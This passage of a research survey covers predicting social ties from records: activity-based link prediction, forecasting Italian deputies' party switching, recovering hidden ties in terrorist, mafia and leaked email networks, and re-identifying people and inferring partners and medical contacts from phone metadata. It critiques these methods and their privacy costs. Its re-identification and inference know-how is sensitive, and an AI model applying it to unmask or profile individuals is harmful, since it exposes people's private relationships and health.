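Their remedy is a separate model of activity. For each person it keeps several running counts of past contacts, in which each contact loses weight as it gets older. With a time constant of one day, a contact from yesterday counts for 0.37 and one from three days ago for 0.05. Other counts fade over seconds or over years. The estimated rate of contact is a weighted sum of these counts plus a constant:

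$$\lambda_u(t) = \mu + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, n_u^k(t)$$

Here n is the count for person u on timescale k, and the model learns only μ and the weights w. There are at most 16 timescales, so the model has at most 17 parameters, which are the same for everyone in the network. Training needs no made-up contacts. It rewards a high estimated rate when somebody acted and penalises a high rate during silence. To combine this model with any existing one, the researchers add β log λ to the existing model's score, choosing β on a separate part of the data.

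Although the activity model does not use the recipient, it beat both DyGFormer and TPNet against historical negatives on four of the five datasets where the researchers tried it alone, all except Reddit. It scored 83.6 on Enron, where DyGFormer scored 76.6, and 91.8 on the student messages, where DyGFormer scored 81.6 and TPNet 86.3. Adding activity to DyGFormer without retraining it raised its score on the student messages to 93.8.

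Adding activity to TPNet helped very little on the voting datasets. Against historical negatives, its score did not change on the Canadian Parliament, and changed by 0.6 points on the US Senate and 1.7 on UN votes, in a single run on each. Most members of a legislature take part every year, so differences in activity probably carry little information there.

The correction helps a lot when an analyst compares pairs across a whole organisation, because it picks out the old relationships that are likely to be active today. It doesn't help predict whom Ann will contact next, because it raises the score of all her possible recipients equally. If a model can score 84 on Enron without any information about the recipient, much of what this historical test measures is who is busy, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at identifying who is close to whom.

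### What the computing costs

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card made for gaming computers. On LastFM, a record of 1.3 million song plays, one pass through the training data took their model 22 seconds, TPNet about nine times as long, and DyGFormer 60 times as long, or roughly 22 minutes. They allowed up to 500 passes, which would take their model about three hours, while 100 passes of DyGFormer would take a day and a half. They ran DyGFormer on LastFM only once because it required so much computation. Their model's speed advantage shrinks on small datasets, and some older models were faster on Enron.

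Computing power is therefore no obstacle for anyone who holds the records of a company or a university, but scoring time grows much faster than training time as the population grows. On a dataset of 1.9 million flights, the model scored about 576,000 pairs in 2.9 seconds, or about 200,000 a second. At that rate, one graphics card would need about a month to score all 500 billion pairs in a population of one million, if the records fitted in its memory. Scoring only the people around a few suspects would take seconds.

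The learned models also compete with methods that need very little computation. EdgeBank requires no training, and the activity model keeps only a few running totals. On the Enron emails, a list of past pairs and a count of recent messages achieve much of the performance that DyGFormer gets with a Transformer.

### Models that work on unfamiliar networks

DyGFormer and the others above learn from one network and make predictions about the same network. A more general tool would work on a new set of records without further training. *A Common Language for Dynamic Graphs*, one of several papers on such tools from November 2026, defines the aim as one fixed set of parameters that scores ties in any network from that network's own history, without matching the people in one network to those in another.

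As late as April 2025, *Transfer Learning for Temporal Link Prediction* described transfer between such networks as unexplored. *StreamTab* (2026), which presents a method for predicting ties without any training, reports that a system called MiNT learned from up to 64 transaction networks and then made forecasts for new ones. But MiNT predicts how a network will grow, which is much easier than predicting who will contact whom. *Temporal Graph Pattern Machine* (2026) reports that a model trained on a single network, of either political events or Google Maps reviews, did better than competing methods on every other network tested.

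The clearest figures come from *Vocabulary-Free Next-Event Prediction on Temporal Graphs* (2026). The experiment used four networks, trained the model on three of them and tested it on the fourth, for each of the four in turn. For comparison it also tested a model trained on the fourth network itself and a simple rule based on how recent past contacts were. Higher scores are better:

| Unfamiliar network | Transferred model | Model trained on that network | Recency rule |
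|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.833 |
| Wikipedia edits | 0.805 | within 0.03 of the transferred model | 0.817 |
| Cryptocurrency transactions | 0.766 | within 0.03 of the transferred model | 0.783 |
| Song plays | 0.151 | 0.333 | 0.166 |

Transfer works surprisingly well on three of the four networks. The model did as well on flights as one trained on flights, and on Wikipedia edits and cryptocurrency it beat a DyGFormer trained on the same network. On song plays it lost more than half of the accuracy. But the recency rule, which has no learned parameters, did slightly better than the transferred model on every network except flights.

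None of the four networks consists of messages between people, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about email or phone records. For a company-sized archive, a transferred model also saves only hours of training on one graphics card. It would help most with a group whose records are too few to train on. But it would still need some history of that group's contacts, and a simple rule about recent contact can use the same history.

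## The Italian Parliament: predicting who will leave their party

Unlike the benchmark datasets, Italian voting records include each member's party, so researchers can test whether past votes predict who will change sides. Italy suits this test because its politicians switch often. In *Predicting party switching through machine learning and open data* (2023), Meneghetti, Pacini and colleagues studied the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, from March 2013 to March 2018. During that period, 31% of its members changed parliamentary group (a party's organisation inside the chamber) at least once.

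### What the model learned from

The Chamber publishes a record of every vote. The researchers downloaded 24,928 votes, most of them on amendments, and calculated how often each deputy did the following in a given period:

- was present
- abstained
- voted in favour
- voted against
- voted in favour of a measure that then passed
- voted the same way as the majority of their own party
- took part in a secret ballot

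The researchers added six personal details about each deputy: year of birth, gender, education, number of terms served, region of birth, and region where elected. They left out the deputy's party and any measure of ideology so that the method could work in other parliaments.

Their model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts people with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a deputy agreed with the party in fewer than 70% of votes and, if so, whether this is the deputy's first term. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its training data. A random forest therefore grows each tree from a different random sample of people, chooses each question from a random subset of the features, and combines the trees' predictions by vote.

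The researchers paired each switcher with a randomly chosen deputy who stayed in one group for the whole term. If a deputy left on 1 June 2015, the model received both deputies' votes from the previous 60 days. Both had faced the same bills, so the model could not recognise switchers by which bills were being voted on. The researchers trained the model on a random half of the pairs, tested it on the other half, and repeated the procedure five times. Half of the deputies in the test were switchers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

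### Accuracy in the 2013–2018 parliament

| What the forecast used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Voting and personal features, last 60 days | 73.3% |
| Voting features only, last 60 days | 71.1% |
| Personal features only | 58.2% |
| Voting features only, 60-day window moved six months back | 62.6% |
| All features, as a series covering the last six months | 79.8% |
| One question: did the deputy agree with the party in fewer than 65% of votes? | 65.6% |

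The personal details added only 2.2 points, less than the 3.7 points by which the results typically varied between repeats. The most useful feature was agreement with the party majority. Typical switchers began to fall below loyal deputies on this measure about six months before they left, and asking one question about it achieved much of what the random forest did.

A longer history helped only when the model received it as a sequence of two-month periods. Averaging over the whole six months did not help, probably because an average hides the direction of change. A deputy whose agreement has fallen steadily from 90% to 70% has the same average as one who has stayed at 80%.

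These figures depend on hindsight in three ways. The 60 days end on the day of the switch, which nobody knows in advance. The loyal partners are deputies who stayed until 2018, so the test excludes those who were wavering but left later, who are probably the hardest to classify. And because the researchers divided the pairs at random instead of by date, the model could learn from departures in 2017 and then be tested on one from 2014.

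### The next parliament

Meneghetti and colleagues repeated the experiment on the parliament of 2018 to 2022, in which 32% of deputies changed group. They retrained the model on the new data, so the result shows whether the method works on a second parliament, but it is little evidence of whether a model trained on one parliament can predict who will change group in the next.

This time the accuracy hardly depended on how soon the switch came. The model relied mainly on where deputies were born. The Five Star Movement, then the largest party, was breaking up and lost a disproportionate number of deputies, many of whom came from the south and the islands. Birthplace was therefore a proxy for membership of a collapsing party, and the model could learn this only because its training data already included the collapse.

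When the researchers removed everyone elected with Five Star, personal features did no better than guessing, at 49.8%, while the random forest reached 61.9% and the 65% rule reached 63.8%. Because the rule uses the same threshold in both parliaments, its score is the study's best evidence that the warning sign carries over from one term to the next. But the sign is weak, since the rule misclassifies more than a third of deputies and guessing would misclassify half.

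### Departures with and without warning

Members of the Lithuanian parliament also vote less like their party before they leave it. *Inference of monopartite networks from bipartite systems with different link types* (Baltakys, 2023) examined 46 changes of affiliation between 1996 and 2021, excluding party renamings. It tested whether each switcher voted like members of the old and new groups more often than chance would explain. The typical switcher's similarity to the old group had lost statistical significance before the switch. Similarity to the new group became significant only afterwards, so votes could hint at who would leave but not at which group they would join.

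Some departures are harder to predict than others. Amelio and Pizzuti (2015), in *Mining and Analyzing the Italian Parliament*, grouped Italian deputies by how often they voted alike in each half-year from 2008 to 2011. In July 2010 a faction left the governing People of Liberty party to found Future and Liberty. Its members still clustered with the government in that half-year and separated from it only in the next one. The founders of another group, People and Territory, were easier to predict. Most of them came from the centre-left, and they switched to supporting the government in December 2010. They had voted alike since 2008, and some had been moving towards the government's side since about the end of 2009. However, the researchers already knew who had joined the new group, and other sets of deputies may have voted alike for just as long without founding one.

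People of Liberty split again in November 2013, and the deputies who followed Silvio Berlusconi into a new party, Forza Italia, left the government. *Voting Behavior, Coalitions and Government Strength through a Complex Network Analysis* (Dal Maso, Pompa and colleagues, 2014) found that these deputies moved from the core of the government's voting bloc to fairly central positions in the opposition's. They were following their leader's decision, so a falling rate of agreement would not have predicted their departure.

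Tactical moves are even harder to forecast from votes, because someone who leaves as a favour to the party has no reason to vote against it first. *È iniziato il "mercato" dei parlamentari in vista delle elezioni* (Gonzato, 2026) reports that Italy's larger parties have begun lending members to small allies, which helps the allies avoid new rules on collecting signatures before the 2027 election. On 12 October a deputy from Fratelli d'Italia, the prime minister's party, joined a small southern party in this way.

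### Why attendance at secret ballots is informative

The Chamber's records of secret ballots show who took part but not how they voted. Meneghetti and colleagues found that participation alone helped identify deputies who had already changed groups. From about 20 months into the 2013 parliament, it was the most informative feature. In the last six months of the term, a model using only participation correctly classified 67.5% of past switchers and 87.8% of other deputies.

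The likely reason is that deputies choose whether to attend. A deputy who votes against the party in an open ballot risks displeasing its leaders, but can oppose the party safely by turning up for a secret one. Dissenters therefore have a stronger reason than loyal members to attend secret ballots, and the record shows who attended but not how they voted. The researchers take switchers' attendance as a sign that they care about policy, since someone who only wants a better post gains nothing from an anonymous vote.

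The difference in secret ballots may also come from how the votes were counted. The researchers counted a switcher's votes only up to the day of the switch, but counted everyone else's up to the date of the test. If the Chamber held more secret ballots early in the term, they would make up a larger share of past switchers' votes even if switchers had behaved like everyone else. The forecasting experiment avoids this problem by comparing both members of a pair over the same 60 days, and its most useful feature was agreement with the party. Past switchers also differed from deputies who would switch later, which suggests that secret ballots did little to reveal a departure in advance. A party leader who treated frequent voting in secret ballots as a sign of disloyalty would probably suspect many members who were only being diligent.

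### What a party whip could do with the forecast

If 31% of deputies leave their party over five years, about 1% leave in an average 60-day period, or about 6 in a chamber of 630. If the model classifies both leavers and stayers correctly 73% of the time, it would flag four or five of the leavers and about 168 of the 624 stayers. Under 3% of the flagged deputies would leave in that period. With a six-month history and 80% accuracy, the share would be just under 4%. For half of the flagged deputies to be leavers, a model that catches 73% of leavers could wrongly flag only about 1 in 136 stayers.

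The base rate may now be slightly lower. Zazoom's *La politica come un taxi* (2026), a short news item, reports 86 changes of group since the current parliament began in 2022. That is between 0.6% and 0.9% of members every 60 days, depending on whether the count covers one chamber or both. The rate also varies over time, because deputies often leave together when a government changes or a new party forms.

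The calculation somewhat understates how useful the model is. Some of the 168 would leave later in the term, and a whip (the member who gets colleagues to turn up and vote with the party) doesn't need a list that is mostly right. In a party of 100 deputies, about one will leave in the next 60 days. A whip who phones ten deputies at random has a 10% chance of reaching that one. If the whip picks the ten at random from those the model flags, the chance is about 27%. It would probably be higher for the ten deputies with the most trees voting "switcher", but the researchers reported accuracy on balanced pairs, not how often the highest-ranked deputies switch.

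A whip can tolerate many false alarms if each leads only to a phone call. The harm is greater if a loyal deputy loses a committee post or a place on the party's list at the next election. A whip also learns less from the forecast than the percentages suggest, because it rests mainly on how often a deputy votes against the party, which whips already watch. It may be more useful to outsiders, such as a rival party looking for recruits, who can run it on all 630 deputies with public data and no contacts inside the group.

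Party leaders often care more about how members will vote than about who will leave. *Political Actor Agent* (2024) describes a system in which a language model plays each legislator and predicts their votes from a profile that includes 20 of their earlier votes. The system needs no training on voting data, and its accuracy was similar to or better than that of methods that also use large amounts of social media data. This makes it practical to predict the votes of new members with short records.

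### Alliances in voting networks

Researchers also use votes to map alliances across a whole legislature. The usual method joins each pair of legislators by a tie whose strength is the share of votes on which they agreed. Waugh, Pei and colleagues (2011), in *Party Polarization in Congress*, built such a network for the House and another for the Senate in each of the first 109 US Congresses. They measured polarisation by modularity, which compares the strength of ties inside groups with what chance would produce:

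$$Q = \sum_{c} \left( \frac{W_c}{m} - \left( \frac{S_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right)$$

Here m is the total strength of all ties in the network, and W is the total strength of the ties inside group c. S is the sum of each member's total tie strength, including ties to outsiders. The first fraction is the share of the network's strength that lies inside the group, and the squared fraction is the share expected there by chance. A computer searches for the division into groups with the highest Q, without any information about parties.

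For example, suppose four legislators form two pairs. Partners agree on 90% of votes, and legislators from different pairs agree on 30%. The two ties within pairs add up to 1.8 and the four ties between pairs add up to 1.2, so 60% of the total strength is within pairs. The share expected by chance is 50%, so Q is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If legislators from different pairs never agreed, Q would be 0.5.

The researchers then asked whether modularity in one Congress predicts a change of majority party in the next. In the House, such changes were most common when modularity was medium, roughly 0.15 to 0.30. They argue that legislators in a weakly divided House have little reason to organise a change, while the majority in a strongly divided one is too cohesive to dislodge. In between, alliances are forming or breaking up. The House pattern is based on 27 changes of majority, and it was weak in the Senate.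 The method also predicts only changes of majority, so it doesn't identify which members will defect.

Agreement can be a poor guide to alliance when nearly everybody cooperates to some extent. In the benchmark data on US senators, a single co-sponsored bill counts as a tie. *Detecting coalitions by optimally partitioning signed networks of political collaboration* (Aref and Neal, 2020) uses data that avoid this problem by comparing the number of bills two legislators co-sponsored with the number expected if each had picked bills at random, given how many bills each one sponsors and how popular each bill is. Two legislators have a positive tie if they share significantly more bills than expected and a negative tie if they share significantly fewer. Earl Blumenauer and Sheila Jackson Lee, both Democrats in the House, had co-sponsored 242 of the same bills but received a negative tie because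 this was far below the expected number.

Aref and Neal then split each chamber into two coalitions, minimizing the total number of negative ties within coalitions and positive ties between them. From 1979 to 2016, the larger coalition was increasingly made up of a single party. Aref and Neal note that politicians have good reasons to hide their real relationships, which is why researchers infer them from records. But co-sponsoring a bill is also public, so alliances that politicians want to hide may well be missing from these networks.

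### Accountability and pressure

Voters need these records to judge their representatives. A deputy who changes sides can alter the balance of power without an election, and nobody in Italy can stop it because the constitution frees members of parliament from any binding mandate. Tucci (2026) notes in *Il trasformismo dei parlamentari* that parliament has tried to discourage switching through its own rules. Otherwise, the main check is the next election. Meneghetti and colleagues cite studies which found that voters punish switchers, but voters can do this only if they know who switched.

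The same records are useful to party leaders. Benesch, Bütler and Hofer studied the effect of publishing votes in Switzerland, where the upper house voted by show of hands until 2014, then adopted electronic voting and published lists of names for some types of vote. They used the lower house, which had published its members' votes for years, as the comparison. After the reform, the rate at which members of the upper house broke with their party fell by 1.9 percentage points, from about 10%. Upper house votes were not truly private before the reform, since video recordings had been online since 2006. But the reform made it easy to find out how a member voted without watching the footage.

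The pressure seems to have come more from parties than from voters. Retiring members did not change their behaviour. Among those who stood again, members with safe seats moved further towards the party line than those who had won narrowly and had more reason to please their voters. Members from the same canton but different parties also voted alike less often after the reform, which Benesch and colleagues regard as a loss for voters, at least in the short run.

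## Covert groups and leaked messages: recovering ties missing from the record

Criminal and terrorist groups try to leave no record of who works with whom, so investigators usually see only part of the network and have to guess the rest. In *Missing Links in Public Email and Covert Networks*, Boudourides (2026) tested whether standard methods can fill the gaps. He hid about 30% of the recorded interactions in six covert networks and four email networks, then measured how well each method distinguished the hidden interactions from ones that never happened.

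### What the test hides

The covert networks come from a collection distributed with UCINET, a program for network analysis. Four cover bombings in Indonesia by the Islamist group Jemaah Islamiyah, one covers the al-Qaeda cell in Hamburg around the time of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and one covers a London street gang. Researchers pieced together the ties from investigative records and open sources, so the ties aren't communication metadata, although a program handles them the same way. JJATT's *Bali bombings 2005, Indonesia*, an entry in a database of terrorist networks, covers 27 people and grades each relationship from acquaintance to "would die for each other". Boudourides's version of this network has nine people.

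The email networks cover the 100 most active people in the Enron archive, a European research institution, a Spanish university, and the correspondence of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Boudourides collected the sender, recipients and time of each Epstein message from a public website. Two people have a tie if either ever wrote to the other.

In each network, Boudourides listed every tie and every group of three or more people who all have ties with one another. He hid each item with a probability of 30%, and when he hid a group, he also removed every tie between its members. A tie that belongs to exactly one triangle therefore stays visible only if neither it nor the triangle is hidden, which happens 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). He then used each method to score the hidden items, mixed with random sets of people of the same size, based only on what remained visible.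 He ran ten trials and averaged the AUC.

### Scoring pairs, groups and whole networks

He used common neighbours and Adamic-Adar for pairs. Predicting groups is called hyperlink prediction, and the simplest score for a group is the average of the scores of all its pairs. For example, if the three pairs in a group of three people share two, one and no contacts, the group's average for common neighbours is 1. This average cannot distinguish a cell that meets from three people whose acquaintances happen to overlap. CHESHIRE, a neural network, learns from the visible groups instead. It describes each person by a list of numbers based on the groups they belong to, adjusts each list using those of the other members of the candidate group, and turns the result into one score.

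The third method is an exponential random graph model, or ERGM. It assumes that networks with certain features, such as many triangles, are more likely than others, and estimates from the visible ties how much each feature matters. The probability p of a tie between i and j then depends on how much that tie would change each feature:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \sum_k \theta_k\,\Delta_k$$

Here Δ is the change in feature k and θ is its weight. For the Hamburg cell, Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen (2025), in *In the Shadow of Silence*, estimated weights of −4.06 for each tie, −0.14 for a measure of how concentrated ties are on the same people, and 1.49 for a measure of shared contacts. If two members have one contact each, and those contacts are different people, a tie between the two members changes the features by 1, 2 and 0. The weighted sum is −4.34, which gives a tie probability of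 about 1.3%. If both members have the same contact, the tie completes a triangle and the third feature rises by 3, so the sum is 0.13 and the probability is 53%. Boudourides reports results for a simpler version with only the first and third features.

| Network | People | Ties | Adamic-Adar (pairs) | ERGM | CHESHIRE (groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali bombing 2005 | 9 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
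| Australian embassy bombing 2004 | 10 | 15 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Hamburg cell 2001 | 12 | 23 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Christmas Eve bombings 2000 | 14 | 16 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Bali bombing 2002 | 15 | 24 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| London gang | 50 | 85 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Epstein emails, core | 100 | unclear | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Enron emails, core | 100 | 1,487 | 0.82 | 0.70 | – |
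| Spanish university emails | 1,133 | 5,451 | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
| European research institution emails | 986 | 16,064 | 0.94 | 0.53 | – |

Adamic-Adar scores pairs by their shared contacts, so it does best where there are many triangles. The research institution has more than six triangles per tie and the Hamburg cell has one, but the Christmas Eve network has only five triangles for 16 ties. The ERGM does about as well as Adamic-Adar on the covert networks and clearly worse on all the email ones. Boudourides attributes this to the shortcut he used to estimate the ERGM's weights, which is unreliable in large, sparse networks. He did not run CHESHIRE on the three networks marked with a dash because listing all their groups would have taken too much computation. On the others, CHESHIRE always beat the simple averages, with the largest gap on the Epstein emails (0.91 to 0.57).

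The paper gives the same figures (543 ties, 161 triangles and a density of 0.0060) for the full Epstein network of 426 people and for its core, the 100 most active members. Density is the share of possible pairs that have a tie. The figures fit the full network, where 543 ties make up 0.6% of the 90,525 possible pairs, but in the core they would make up 11%. CHESHIRE scored 0.91 on the core and 0.89 on the full network, so Boudourides probably did test two different networks and repeated one line of the description by mistake. Readers can't tell how many ties the core had, so they can't judge how hard that test was.

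### Why the scores flatter the methods

The covert networks are very small. Hiding 30% of the 15 ties in the 2005 Bali network removes only about five, so a change in one pair's ranking can move the AUC by several points. The ERGM's AUC on that network had a standard deviation of 0.225 across the ten trials, so the difference between its 0.84 and Adamic-Adar's 0.90 is too small to show which method is better.

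The base rate of real ties is also far higher than investigators would normally face. Nine people form 36 pairs. With five ties hidden, 26 pairs have no visible tie, and five of those pairs are actually tied, so a random guess is right 19% of the time. The list of nine people came from an investigation after the bombings, so the researchers already knew whom to include.

The way people compile such networks may even make removed ties easy to predict. JJATT's code book counts having "worked closely on a bombing together" as a relationship. If a coder gives a tie to every pair in a team of four, the team has six ties, and any one of them is easy to restore from the other five. A method that does this has recovered the coder's rule, which is no evidence that it would find a relationship the coder didn't know about.

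The random non-ties also help in the large email networks, as they did in the Enron benchmark. They matter much less in a network of nine members, which has only 21 non-ties to choose from.

### Gaps that are not random

The biggest weakness of the test is its random deletion, because gaps in covert data tend to cluster, as Januar and colleagues explain. Someone who hides one contact will probably hide others. Investigators have limited time and concentrate on the people they already consider important, so they overlook the relationships of everyone else. A small group that meets only in secret can be missing from the data entirely.

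Shared-contact scores work poorly when someone hides all their contacts. If Ann hides only her contact with Dan, their mutual acquaintances still suggest a tie. If she hides all her contacts, she shares none with anybody in the record, so every pair that includes her scores zero.

Januar and colleagues simulated such gaps in six covert networks from the UCINET collection, hiding 10%, 35% or 60% of the pairs, and fitted ERGMs to what remained. The estimates were biased, and choosing a better model did little to correct them. In one version of the simulation, the odds of being hidden were about 2.2 times as high for pairs with a real tie as for pairs without one, other things being equal. The researchers assumed this figure, since the true one is unknown.

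Boudourides tried one non-random pattern, hiding the interactions of well-connected people more often, but he reported the results only for the ERGM. Its average over the six covert networks hardly changed, from 0.81 to 0.82. This is mildly reassuring, but we can't tell from it how Adamic-Adar or CHESHIRE would perform.

He, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Link Prediction Accuracy on Real-World Networks Under Non-Uniform Missing Edge Patterns*, using nine methods on 250 networks with 20 patterns of missing ties. AUCs were slightly lower for nearly every method when the visible ties came from following long chains from person to person, which they liken to some observations of criminal activity. In social networks, methods did better when the sample kept the ties among a selected set of people than when it kept scattered ties. The ties to be restored were always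 the same random 20%, and only the visible part varied, so the study measures how methods cope with a skewed view of a network. It leaves open whether they can find ties that somebody chose to hide.

None of these methods can find a person who is missing from the data altogether. In *Criminal Network*, a dataset from an investigation of the Sicilian Mafia, phone taps produced a network of 100 people and police observation of meetings produced one of 101, but only 47 people appear in both. An analyst with only the phone network would have missed 54 of the people at the meetings. Legal limits on wiretaps cause some gaps of this kind. According to *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, Italian police may tap a person's phone for at most 40 days, with an extension of up to 20.

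### Groups in the US diplomatic cables

Boudourides had to infer groups from pairs, so a "group" in his email networks is a set of people who all wrote to one another at some time, though perhaps never all at once. The US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010 record groups directly, because each cable lists its sender and all its recipients. *Revealing Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Networks* (Rondeau, Wernli and Bouffanais, 2025) extracted 27,153 groupings among 259 embassies and consulates using only the cables' senders, recipients and times.

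Their method imagines a piece of news that travels at random. From one mission it picks a cable that the mission sent or received, favouring cables with more participants, then moves to one of the participants, with double weight on the sender. Repeating this many times gives each mission a distribution, the chance that news starting there reaches each other mission within a few steps. A group e of t missions scores highly if its members' distributions S are alike:

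$$score(e) = 1 - \frac{JS(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{\log_2 t}$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical, which gives a score of 1, and log₂ t when they do not overlap at all, which gives a score of 0.

The researchers then asked whether real groups score higher than fakes, which they made by replacing some members of real ones. The AUCs for their best version of the method depend almost entirely on the replacements:

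| How they made the fake group | 3–6 missions | 7–10 missions | 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced half the members at random | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Replaced two members at random | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Replaced two members with similarly active missions | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The method is barely better than guessing when an intruder is as active as the mission it replaces. Much of its apparent accuracy came from picking out missions that were too quiet or too busy to belong. The same test on the Enron emails gave 0.80 to 0.91, so activity does not always explain all of the method's accuracy. But the result for missions casts doubt on CHESHIRE's 0.91 for the Epstein emails, because Boudourides also compared real groups with random ones and matched them only on size, not activity.

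In a harder task, Rondeau and colleagues removed half the members of a group and had the method name them. They report that it recovered combinations of missions absent from its training data, and that its advantage over simpler methods grew with the size of the group. However, about 94% of the missing members in groups of three to six belonged to combinations that had appeared in the training data, compared with 42% in groups of 11 or more. The held-out groups were a random sample from the same archive, not from a later period, so the experiment did not test forecasting. The archive contains no top-secret cables, so nobody can check the method on the contacts that diplomats guarded most closely.

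### Predictions checked against court papers

*Link Prediction in Criminal Networks* (Berlusconi, Calderoni and colleagues, 2016) came closer to a real test, using wiretap records from Operation Oversize, an Italian investigation from 2000 to 2006 into drug trafficking, murders and robberies by a group linked to the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. The records contain 247 ties among 182 people, and the other 16,224 pairs have no recorded call. The researchers predicted a tie between every such pair with at least three shared contacts, 17 in all, then searched the court papers for signs that the two people had known each other.

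They judged 16 of the 17 likely. One is close to confirmed, because police recorded a suspect telling a third person about the other's arrest. The evidence for most of the rest is circumstantial. For example, three retailers bought drugs from the same wholesalers in the same province, and a trafficker's brother probably knew the fugitive whom the trafficker was helping.

Such circumstances are weak support, because the method predicts ties from shared contacts and two people with the same suppliers have shared contacts by definition. The researchers also knew which pairs the method had flagged when they read the papers, and they did not check a comparison set of unflagged pairs. In their favour, they did not confirm every prediction. Resource allocation, the variant that divides by a shared contact's number of ties, produced 12 other pairs, and the researchers found no strong evidence in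 the papers for any of them.

A mutual friend makes two students more likely to meet, but an intermediary in a covert group such as a drug ring may be there to keep two people from meeting. One of those 12 pairs had a shared contact who probably acted as a go-between, and the researchers note that this would make a direct tie unnecessary. The same doubt applies to the links the first method predicted between a wholesaler and the three retailers, because he dealt with them through subordinates and police never confirmed any direct contact.

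### What a predicted tie can justify

Berlusconi and colleagues present their predictions as ties for police to investigate, which is a reasonable use. The list is short, at 17 pairs out of 16,224, and police can reread files they already hold with little effort and without intruding on anyone new. Counts of shared contacts are also useful because an officer can explain them to a colleague or a judge. *Missing links prediction* (2026) found that methods people can inspect are faster than black-box machine learning and can compete with it at restoring missing ties.

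Calderoni, Catanese and De Meo argue that accurate predictions could reveal likely collaborators early enough to prevent crimes. The evidence so far does not support that, because neither the deletion experiments nor the Oversize study followed people over time to see who later collaborated.

The program computes a predicted tie from ties already on file, so the prediction does not prove that two people know each other. A prosecutor who cited both the shared suppliers and the predicted tie would be counting the same evidence twice. Even proof of contact would not prove a crime. Of the 247 ties that police recorded in Oversize, 58 were missing from the arrest warrant and 134 from the judgment. Some of the missing ties involved people who had only bought small amounts of drugs, and others came from calls about unrelated matters.

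A flag can also affect how officers read what they find next. Januar and colleagues cite experiments in which police officers' first impression of a suspect's guilt predicted how they later judged ambiguous evidence. Analysts can make the same mistake with data if they record predicted ties as observed ones. In Oversize, suspects n24 and n40 shared two contacts, one too few for a flag. Both had a predicted tie to n147. If analysts recorded those two predictions as observed ties, the pair would have a third shared contact, and the next run would flag them as well.

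## Telephone records: identifying people, their partners and their fading ties

Phone companies have a record of nearly every call their customers make, whereas investigators of covert groups have only fragments. Researchers at Stanford University used phone records to identify people's contacts, partners and doctors. A team led from Imperial College London re-identified people in data without names, and a team at the University of Notre Dame predicted which pairs of people would stop calling each other.

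### Putting names to numbers

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. President Obama answered critics by pointing out that the database contained no names. In *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016), Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell tested how much leaving out names protects people.

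Volunteers installed an Android app called MetaPhone, which copied their phones' call and text logs. It also collected information from their Facebook accounts, which the researchers used to check their predictions. Akpan (2016) reports in *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* that 823 adults from 45 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico took part. Their logs held 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts, involving 62,229 different numbers.

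Mutchler (2013), in *MetaPhone*, a series of blog posts written with Mayer, described a first attempt to identify phone numbers. The researchers looked up 5,000 of them in three free directories. Yelp matched 7.6%, Google Places 13.7% and Facebook 12.3%, and together they matched 27.1%. The researchers then searched Google for each of 100 numbers, which took less than an hour and identified 60. Adding the three directories raised the count to 73, and adding Intelius, a cheap people-search service, raised it to 91.

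The final study had similar results. The free directories matched 32% of 30,000 numbers, and the share rose to 82% after the researchers paid $19.95 for a public-records service and spent 70 minutes on Google. The 82% must come from a much smaller sample, because 70 minutes is too short to search for 30,000 numbers by hand. It also covers all the numbers the volunteers were in touch with, including businesses that want to be found, so the share for private individuals is probably lower. Even so, leaving names out of a phone database gives little protection, because anyone with a credit card and a few hours can identify most of the numbers.

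### Finding the partner

The researchers could usually identify a volunteer's partner by counting calls or texts. In the final study, ranking contacts by number of calls identified the partner 80% of the time, and ranking them by number of texts, 76%. The average volunteer had contact with at least 76 numbers, so a random pick would have been right about 1% of the time. A gap that large is very unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

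But this test included only people who had a partner. An earlier *MetaPhone* post by Mutchler (2013) described the harder problem of telling who had one. A program guessed each volunteer's relationship status from that of the five others with the most similar patterns of calls and texts. On a cautious setting, it found about six in ten of the people with partners and wrongly flagged relatively few single people as having one. On a looser setting, it found more than eight in ten but wrongly flagged a third of the single people. If half of a population is single, about seven in ten of the people flagged on the looser setting would have a partner.

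Only about a quarter of the volunteers had made their relationship status visible to strangers on Facebook, so the logs revealed something the rest had not made public. But all of them had declared the relationship to Facebook. A couple hiding an affair may well avoid calling each other, and the study can't show how often the method would find such couples.

### Health, religion and guns

To infer more sensitive facts, the researchers looked at which organisations people called. Mutchler (2014), in *metaphone the sensitivity of telephone metadata*, covered 546 participants, who had been in touch with 33,688 numbers. Yelp and Google Places identified 6,107 of these. The researchers then labelled the organisations by type and counted how many participants had at least one call with each:

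| Type of organisation | Participants with at least one call |
|---|---|
| Health services | 57% |
| Financial services | 40% |
| Pharmacies | 30% |
| Legal services | 10% |
| Religious organisations | 8% |
| Gun sales and repair | 7% |
| Political campaigns and officeholders | 4% |

A call to a health service reveals very little, since most people make one. Calls to specialists reveal more because they are rarer. About 2% of participants, or 11 people, had calls with a cardiologist, and about 1% with a cancer clinic. But some people call a cardiologist on behalf of a parent, and a single call isn't enough to tell them apart from patients.

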